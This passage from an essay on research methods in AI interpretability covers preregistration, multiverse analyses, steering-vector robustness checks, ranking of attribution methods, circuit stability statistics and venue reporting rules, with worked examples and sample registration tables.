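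Raj looked at the three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning only after that. For each limit on lost accuracy, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest gain among those whose loss stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. Once these choices were made, nothing could change, even if a test failed.

Across 109 distinct settings, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the test questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two. Selection evidently introduced little bias here, perhaps because Raj averaged probabilities over 68 to 300 questions instead of counting right answers on 50.

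The settings met the capability limits much less consistently on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings (72.7%) passed both tests, and with a limit of five points, 43 of 56 (76.8%) did. Without the second set of benchmark questions, all of these settings would have looked acceptable.

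This is partly to be expected, because a rule that picks the most effective coefficient allowed will often choose settings close to the limit. Raj adds that some failures at the one-point limit may come from conservative confidence intervals rather than real damage. Suppose steering corrects the model's answers to 4% of 1,500 questions and makes its answers to another 4% wrong. Accuracy is unchanged, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is more than one percentage point below zero, so the setting fails.

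Raj ran the control directions only after fixing the settings, with 20 of each kind per setting. The steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the controls at about 96% of settings for random directions of equal norm, 84% for directions matched on side effects and 72.5% for directions computed from shuffled labels. In Llama 3.1, the figure for shuffled labels was only 53%. That result is weaker evidence against the steering vectors than it looks, because Luo and colleagues found that shuffled vectors can keep much of the concept. Raj treats all these percentages as descriptive, because 20 directions are too few to estimate a percentile precisely.

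Testing on new questions of the same kind cannot show whether an effect extends to other kinds. Of the three behaviours that Raj tested in free text, only sycophancy moved in both intended directions. The refusal rating was 2.62 out of 4 without steering. It fell to 2.25 with a negative coefficient, but also fell slightly, to 2.51, with a positive one. Raj also made sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. But where the vector clearly worked on its own subject, the median gain on the other subject was less than half as large.

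### Registered studies so far

A frozen protocol convinces only readers who believe it was frozen, so researchers register it. Machine-learning researchers tried a strict version of preregistration in a small computer-vision trial in 2019, then at NeurIPS, a large conference, in 2020. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* describes a second NeurIPS trial in 2021. Authors submitted a paper without results, reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the motive was that researchers often leave out negative results, so other groups waste time repeating the same experiments. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people who debate preregistration often don't make clear whether they mean this reviewed version or only a dated plan.

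Recent interpretability studies mostly use a dated plan, as Mahale did for the grid of circuits. The most ambitious example for steering is *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* by Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026). They studied calculations that fail because a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. Using 1,000 solutions from five models, they identified the layers that write the sign and set numerical pass marks for their predictions. They committed these to a repository before scoring 2,253 new solutions.

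To steer the sign, they took a direction d of length 1 that separates "−" from "+" and replaced the output h of the chosen layers with

h − α(h·d)d

At α = 1, the intervention removes the component along d, and at α = 3 it pushes that component well past zero. In Llama 3.3 70B, it flipped the sign in 13 of 14 new cases where the model had wrongly written a minus sign during integration by parts. In Phi-4, it flipped only about 4% of such errors, although the sign was represented just as clearly in the late layers. The researchers had predicted this failure. Of their 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and they also report the six that did not.

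The registration makes the result for Phi-4 more credible, because readers know that Agarwal and colleagues did not choose a convenient strength after seeing the new data, but it doesn't make the result independent of the strength. On the earlier data, steering a single layer of Phi-4 at α = 12 flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors. Some of their main figures also combine the two batches, which mixes the data used to choose the layers with the data used to test them, though Agarwal and colleagues also report results for the new batch separately.

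A registration is most useful when the prediction fails. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, registered a measure that gave a correlation of 0.41 in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The researchers traced this to differences in the size of the feature groups, developed a new measure on part of the data and froze it before scoring the rest. They still report the original measure as a failed prediction. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which tests ways of grading explanations of neurons, the researchers wrote down decision rules before several follow-up tests and reported one outcome as "not shown".

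Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, turns such precautions into a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers the test, and only then generates the test data and applies the test to new models.
2. **Intervene.** The researcher changes the mechanism directly, with controls and several strengths of intervention.
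3. **Validate.** The researcher checks whether the claim still holds under different conditions, without retuning any setting.

Bugaud preregistered tests of a claim that some internal dimensions of small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, do not respond to the input. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds, which is encouraging because a procedure that passed everything would be useless. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the cases that the registered test flagged were correct, and the test found 92.0% of all true cases. But small networks take little compute to train. Someone who studies a large language model can't train 300 new ones, and usually has to use new prompts and a few other models instead.

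*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for a neighbouring field, in which researchers give language models tasks psychologists give to people. The researcher records the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for excluding responses and the decision rule. The researcher also reports how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Plans may have stages, as long as the researcher writes the rule for moving between them in advance. For example, if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%, the researcher switches to harder questions from a reserve set.

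To show why preregistration is needed, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number biases a model's estimates, as it does people's. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from a bias opposite to the human one to a bias stronger than people usually show. The specifications included nine models, which can form 84 different sets of three, so a researcher could select three that showed the same effect and report it as "consistent".

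### Two model registrations

The following drafts apply these ideas to a steering claim and to a claim about a visualized unit. The numbers are illustrative, and a researcher would adjust them to the effect they care about. The first concerns the refusal vector described at the start:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Adding the vector makes Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmless requests |
| Vector | Mean difference between 200 refused and 200 answered requests, read at the last prompt token |
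| Selection rule | On 150 harmless requests, try layers 8 to 20 with pushes of 10%, 20% and 40% of the typical activation norm. Keep the setting with the most refusals among those with at least 95% fluent responses. Break ties by the weaker push, then the earlier layer |
| Test data | 400 harmless requests, which a colleague writes after registration |
| Outcome | Rise in the refusal rate in free text, rated by a named model version with a fixed prompt |
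| Controls | 100 random directions, matched on side effects |
| Exclusions | None. Unfinished or incoherent responses count as non-refusals |
| Success | The whole 95% interval for the rise lies above 20 points, and at most one control does as well |
| Failure | The whole interval lies below 20 points, two or more controls do as well, or no setting is fluent enough to select |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

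If the unsteered model refuses almost none of the 400 requests, the interval extends at most about five points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish a 10-point rise from a 30-point rise. Incoherent responses count as non-refusals because excluding them could inflate the refusal rate for a vector that damages the model's output. If the vector fails the test, trying a different layer would require new requests and a new registration.

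The second draft concerns unit 143 of GoogLeNet, the apparent fur detector:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The unit responds to fur, more than to the shape of a dog's head or to other fine textures |
| Use of the optimized images | They suggest the hypothesis but do not count as evidence. The researcher lists every visualization setting tried |
| Test data | 200 close-ups of fur with no head in view and 200 photographs of the heads of smooth dog statues, none of them previously run through the network |
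| Controls | 200 photographs of other fine textures, such as grass and gravel |
| Outcome | The probability that a random fur photograph activates the unit more than a random photograph from each other group, using the average activation over all positions |
| Exclusions | Before the test, two people who have not seen any activations remove photographs that are in the wrong group |
| Success | Both 95% intervals lie wholly above 0.75 |
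| Failure | Either interval lies wholly below 0.75 |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

With this registration, the researcher can still tune the regularizer, the coordinates and the seed until the picture looks convincing, because the claim no longer depends on the picture. The two comparisons also help explain a failure. If the unit responds more strongly to fur than to the statues, but no more strongly than to the gravel, it probably responds to fine texture in general.

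Exclusion rules are hard to write without a pilot. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the researchers selected autoencoder features on one part of their text and judged them on another. Their first twelve "most selective" features were useless because the words that most strongly activated them occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. They therefore required at least 60 occurrences before scoring a feature. A researcher who finds such a problem in exploratory data can register the minimum before the final test and avoid having to explain a deviation.

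### Objections and replies

Most interpretability research is exploratory, and researchers cannot preregister a hypothesis they do not yet have. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) considered preregistration probably impractical for this reason, and suggested regularly releasing new data or rotating the official test sets. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, which concerns charts and other data displays, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) likewise see a clearer benefit for controlled experiments than for design work. They call a registration "a plan, not a prison" because researchers may depart from it if they disclose and explain the change.

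The objection does not apply to the last step of a project, when researchers turn what they found into a general claim. They can explore on one model, unit or random seed and confirm on another. The claim determines what they should hold back. New prompts can test whether a vector controls refusal in one version of Llama. If the corresponding vector in Qwen fails to control refusal, the claim about Llama may still be true, but the failure is evidence against a claim about language models in general.

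A researcher can also run the whole experiment in an evening, see that it works and register it the next morning. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who say of experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because nothing else discourages people from trying settings until one works. Vaccaro is right about the need, but registration doesn't stop anyone from running the experiment first, and the question about pilot runs relies on honest answers. Test data that don't yet exist at registration offer better protection, as in Bugaud's procedure. A colleague can write the prompts afterwards, or a later public lottery draw can determine which units to test.

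Researchers also often fail to follow their plans. *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, by Clayson, Carbine and colleagues, covers preregistered studies of electrical brain activity. Of 385 such studies, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those kept fully to their plans, according to The Transmitter's neuroscience newsletter, *Null and Noteworthy*. Clayson suspects lack of time more than bad faith. In psychology, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) found in *Comparing dream to reality* that only 2 of 27 preregistered studies had no deviations from their plans. One study disclosed all of its deviations, and nine disclosed none.

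It is therefore unclear how much registration has improved results in these fields. Vaccaro cites comparisons in which registered studies reported smaller effects and more null results. But when van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones (*Preregistration in practice*, 2024), they did not find the lower proportion of positive results they expected among the registered studies. Interpretability researchers have one advantage over psychologists because they can register the program that will run the test. A program leaves less room for interpretation than a prose description, and anyone can compare the registered version with the final one.

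Some critics doubt the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research that preregistration relies on. Rubin (2020), in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, argues that if "confirmatory" simply means "registered", it is circular to say that registered work is more credible because it is confirmatory. He also considers it irrelevant when a researcher thought of a hypothesis. This is a fair criticism of the label, but the best score in the 110-run example is inflated whatever the researcher was thinking, because the same 50 questions were used to choose the run and to grade it.

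In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz describes a more troubling problem, because it remains even if everyone registers a complete plan and follows it. Journals reward novel results, and results depend on small design choices. Researchers who know their field can guess which choices will produce a novel result and register those, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". For example, a steering researcher who knows that a behaviour responds well in multiple choice and badly in free text could register only the multiple-choice test. The registration would be honest, the data new and the result correct, but readers could still overestimate how well the behaviour can be steered.

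Separate data do not help here, because they guard against chance findings and the problem now is that the test is too narrow. Vaccaro's answer to a similar objection is to register a set of models, prompts and settings, and a rule for combining the results, and then to report every result. The researcher still decides what goes into the set, but a reader can see that free text is missing from it.

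## Robustness checks and reporting

A researcher who has already seen the results cannot preregister the analysis, but can still run a multiverse analysis, or a small version of one. The table gives a minimum for each method:

| Method | Settings to vary | Comparison to include | Summary to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Regularizer, parameterization, seed | The same unit in a network with random weights; photographs that activate the unit | Share of pictures that people unaware of the hypothesis label the same way |
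| Attribution | Baseline, sample count | Heatmap of a network with random weights; an edge detector | For each baseline, overlap of the top-scoring pixels, and how much it changes with twice the samples |
| Activation steering | Layer, strength, token position, prompt set | Random and shuffled-label directions, matched on side effects | Share of settings with the intended effect, median effect, and loss of fluency and accuracy |

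For steering, Luo and colleagues recommend splitting "steering worked" into claims that can fail separately. The average effect of their anti-sycophancy vector carried over to a separate set of questions only in Qwen, and an effect on accuracy did not carry over in any case they tested.

### Which settings belong in the set

Short and colleagues advise deciding which specifications are defensible by judging whole combinations of options rather than each option separately. A coefficient of 4 and steering at every layer may each be reasonable alone but produce gibberish together.

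Defensible specifications can answer different questions. For example, psychologists score some tests by the proportion of correct answers and others by a measure that corrects for a tendency to say yes. Both methods are common, but they measure different things. Short and colleagues therefore add a second step, based on a classification by Del Giudice and Gangestad. The researcher chooses a criterion, such as "estimates the same effect", and sorts the specifications into equivalent (type E), non-equivalent (type N) and uncertain (type U). The researcher then keeps type E, drops type N, and may keep type U if the analysis is exploratory.

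Whether an analysis choice is type E, N or U depends on the claim. If a heatmap is meant to explain why a photograph scores higher for "cat" than a black image does, the number of steps and the sampling seed are type E. A baseline made of training photographs is type N, because it changes the comparison, and it needs its own multiverse analysis. But if the claim is that the cat's ears matter whatever the photograph is compared with, all the baselines belong in the same analysis. Regularizers are often type U, because a stronger penalty may remove noise or part of the feature.

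Researchers can also drop specifications that fail a quality test, for example if fewer than 95% of the steered responses are fluent, but the test must not depend on the result. Short and colleagues warn against ranking specifications by effect size, because a biased measurement can produce a larger effect than an accurate one. They also ask researchers to list each excluded combination and the reason for excluding it.

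The choice of which settings to test can reverse the conclusion of a robustness check. Suppose a researcher tests a steering vector at four layers, with two coefficients and five seeds, and it works at 36 of the 40 settings, or 90%. If the researcher adds 60 settings where the steering is either too weak to matter or strong enough to make the text incoherent, and the vector fails at all of them, the success rate falls to 36% and a sound result looks fragile. Now suppose another vector works at only five of the original 40 settings, all with the same layer and coefficient. A researcher who uses that layer and coefficient and varies only the seed can report that the vector worked five times out of five.

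Adding seeds can easily make a grid look more thorough than it is. Mahale's study of circuits used five seeds, which multiplied the number of specifications by five, but comparing only specifications with the same seed lowered the flip rate from 73.2% to 73.1%. Exclusion rules can also distort a grid. Mahale's rule discarded 0.3% of the specifications under one metric and 78% under another, so the first metric supplied 52% of the surviving claims instead of the planned 25%. Mahale therefore asks researchers to report the discard rate for every option.

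The summary should describe the claim the researcher wants to make. In Mahale's grid, the combination of replacement activations and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric accounted for less than 1%. But the metric had the most influence on how the circuits were interpreted, so someone who looked only at circuit size would have standardized the wrong setting.

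### Ranking methods across settings

The average rank that Wickstrøm and colleagues propose for comparing methods is called the Mean Resilience Rank. For method m, it is

MRR_m = (1/|A|) Σ_a rank_m(a) / M

where A is the set of settings, |A| is their number and M is the number of methods. The rank runs from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest. In their deletion test a low score is good, so a low MRR is good too. With three methods, the worst possible value is 2/3.

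Their scores for handwritten digits, given earlier for two ways of replacing pixels, produce these ranks:

| Method | Rank with uniform noise | Rank with blurring | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| LRP | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

Saliency ranks first even if a researcher reports only the blurring results. But without KernelSHAP in the comparison, Saliency and LRP tie with one win each, so a researcher can influence the ranking by choosing which methods to compare.

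The choice of settings also matters. Over all 18 settings for the same digits, Wickstrøm and colleagues report 0.22 for LRP, 0.37 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for Saliency, which puts LRP first. These figures may contain an error. The reported standard deviation of LRP's ranks, 0.15, is possible only if LRP never came last, but the paper's own scores put it last with uniform noise. Averaged over four datasets, LRP scored 0.29 and KernelSHAP 0.31, too close to justify preferring either.

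Ranks also don't show the margins between methods, so a method that wins narrowly at ten settings and fails badly at eight can look good. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that ranks are not comparable across tasks, that the amount of computation grows quickly, and that a badly chosen set of settings could make manipulation easier. They recommend publishing the ranking for each dataset along with the average.

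### Equal search budgets

Steering methods rarely share a best layer and coefficient, so researchers usually tune each method and compare the best results. This favours whichever method they tune more, because the best of several noisy scores tends to rise with the number of settings tried. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 5 scores is about 3.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 is about 7.5 points too high. A method tuned over 100 settings would therefore appear about 4 points better, on average, than an equally good method tuned over 5.

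Testing the chosen settings on new data removes this illusion, but a longer search still has a real advantage because it is more likely to find a method's good settings if some are better than others. A fair comparison therefore needs both new test data and equal search budgets, including for simple alternatives such as prompting. The BlackboxNLP workshop (2026) invited researchers to retune the baselines of published papers in its reproducibility challenge.

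Even with equal budgets, researchers must still choose how strongly to steer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods at the same coherence. For each method, a program searches for steering coefficients that give coherence scores just above and just below 80, then interpolates the strength of the trait between them. This prevents a method from ranking higher merely because it steered more strongly and produced less coherent text. But steering can have side effects besides reduced coherence. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the benchmark AxBench covers 500 steering targets and includes prompting and fine-tuning, but checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following.

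### Stability statistics and their cost

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating a circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its Jaccard index is above 0.8, meaning that two 100-edge circuits share at least 89 edges. Their own circuits averaged 0.56. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention gradually and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

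Large circuits overlap more by chance, so a fixed threshold on the Jaccard index is a weaker test for them. By Mahale's formula, the expected index for two random circuits in GPT-2 small is about 0.003 if each has 200 edges and about 0.18 if each has 10,000. Researchers should report the chance value next to the measured one.

Many of these checks take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that resampling can reuse stored activations, and that shuffling labels or randomly rotating a layer's activations takes at most one run of the model. A steering sweep can also be quick. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so testing 110 settings of an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 multiple-choice questions of 200 tokens each takes about 1.8 × 10^16 operations, or three minutes on a processor that sustains 10^14 per second.

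Evaluating free text costs much more. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model writes three 256-token responses to each of 200 prompts at all 110 settings. Writing these 66,000 responses takes over 130 times as much computation. If a judge model rates each response once for the behaviour and once for fluency, at $0.002 per rating, the ratings cost $264. For seven behaviours in four models, they cost about $7,400, and adding 20 control directions at every setting raises that to over $155,000. Running the controls only at the chosen settings, as Raj did, avoids most of this cost.

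Testing a random sample of specifications instead of the full grid saves money. If a claim holds in 70% of 1,080 specifications, a sample of 100 will usually estimate that share to within about nine percentage points. A sample is less reliable for finding rare failures. If the claim reverses in 11 of the 1,080 specifications, a sample of 100 misses all of them about a third of the time. Researchers can balance the sample so that every option appears equally often, and should draw it by a fixed rule so that they cannot pick convenient settings.

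Papers should report how many specifications remained at each stage of selection. For example, a paper might state that its authors listed 240 specifications, excluded 60 because the text was incoherent, ran a random 100 of the rest, and found the effect in 71. If they also tried settings informally beforehand, they should report how many, or say that they did not keep count.

### Errors that every setting shares

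A result that holds at 95% of settings is stable but may still be wrong. Short and colleagues warn that the most frequent result in a multiverse is not more likely to be correct for that reason. The specifications usually share data and much of their procedure, so an error in either can affect them all.

Suppose a model answers "true" to a set of reasoning problems whose correct answer is "false", and a steering vector corrects nearly all of them at every layer, strength and seed tested. The researcher could conclude that the vector repairs the model's reasoning when it only makes the model answer "false" more often. Testing more layers would not expose this mistake, but testing problems whose correct answer is "true" would. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test in its checklist for steering studies. The checklist calls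 for confirming that the model still solves problems it could already solve, plotting its answers before and after steering, and measuring how closely the vector matches the directions that produce the answer labels.

Other ways to check whether an explanation is true include comparisons with randomized networks, tests on planted mechanisms, and predictions about interventions not used to find it. A researcher who tests predictions needs to know how many interventions are enough. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this question with circuits for the indirect-object task. They replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads with those from another prompt, and counted the swap as a success if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. For GPT-2 small and five similar models, they tested every subset of 14 influential heads on 2,048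 pairs of prompts, so they knew which subsets really exceeded a given success rate.

Near the threshold, testing all the sets on the same 100 prompts and trusting the best score led to false claims 38% of the time. The alternative that He and colleagues propose keeps collecting data until an average over possible mechanisms explains them at least 1/α times as well as the best mechanism that would make the claim false. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most α. If the claim is true, the expected number of interventions is at least

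log(1/α) / D*

where D* measures how much information each intervention gives, on average, against the closest mechanism that would falsify the claim. With α = 5% and a threshold of 90%, a single set of heads that truly succeeds 95% of the time needs at least about 180 interventions. If it succeeds 92% of the time, it needs about 1,260.

They applied the procedure to language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. This is much stronger evidence than agreement across settings, but only for the claim as worded. The researcher still chooses the threshold and the kind of swap, and certifying one sufficient set does not rule out another. A certificate for one network also does not apply to a retrained one. In ten training runs of one language model, He and colleagues found comparably accurate networks that performed the task with one, two or at least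 three heads.

*Position* makes the general point that "Validation is not identification." In one study it describes, patching the supposedly correct direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a perpendicular direction. Repeating the original patch under more settings would have made the effect look more reliable without revealing that the perpendicular direction also worked.

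### Checklists and venue rules

NeurIPS requires papers to include a checklist on reproducibility, transparency and ethics, and rejects papers without one before review. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reproduces the checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and a brief justification, and a "no" is not generally grounds for rejection. The checklist applies to all of machine learning, so it is not designed around the choices in an interpretability study.

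*Position* proposes that the conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML add rules for causal claims. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make such a claim and what strategy supports it. They would also number their assumptions, test each one or describe what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if it fails. The proposal cites an audit in which none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions. That figure is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, where such a section was unlikely to appear. The paper's smaller audit, of ten papers, also searched the main text and found no such section.

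Researchers have also begun to automate checks. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes AI evaluators that examine a study's code and results and mark each item on a checklist as pass or fail. In one example, the documentation stated that a circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the baseline. The evaluator failed the study for this discrepancy and for reporting no statistical tests.

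BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a special track at its October 2026 workshop for short papers that reproduce established interpretability results. The track encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other datasets and models, but does not require them. The reproducibility challenge also welcomes negative results. None of these venues provides the auditing system that Lan and colleagues call for, or explicitly asks authors how many settings they tried.
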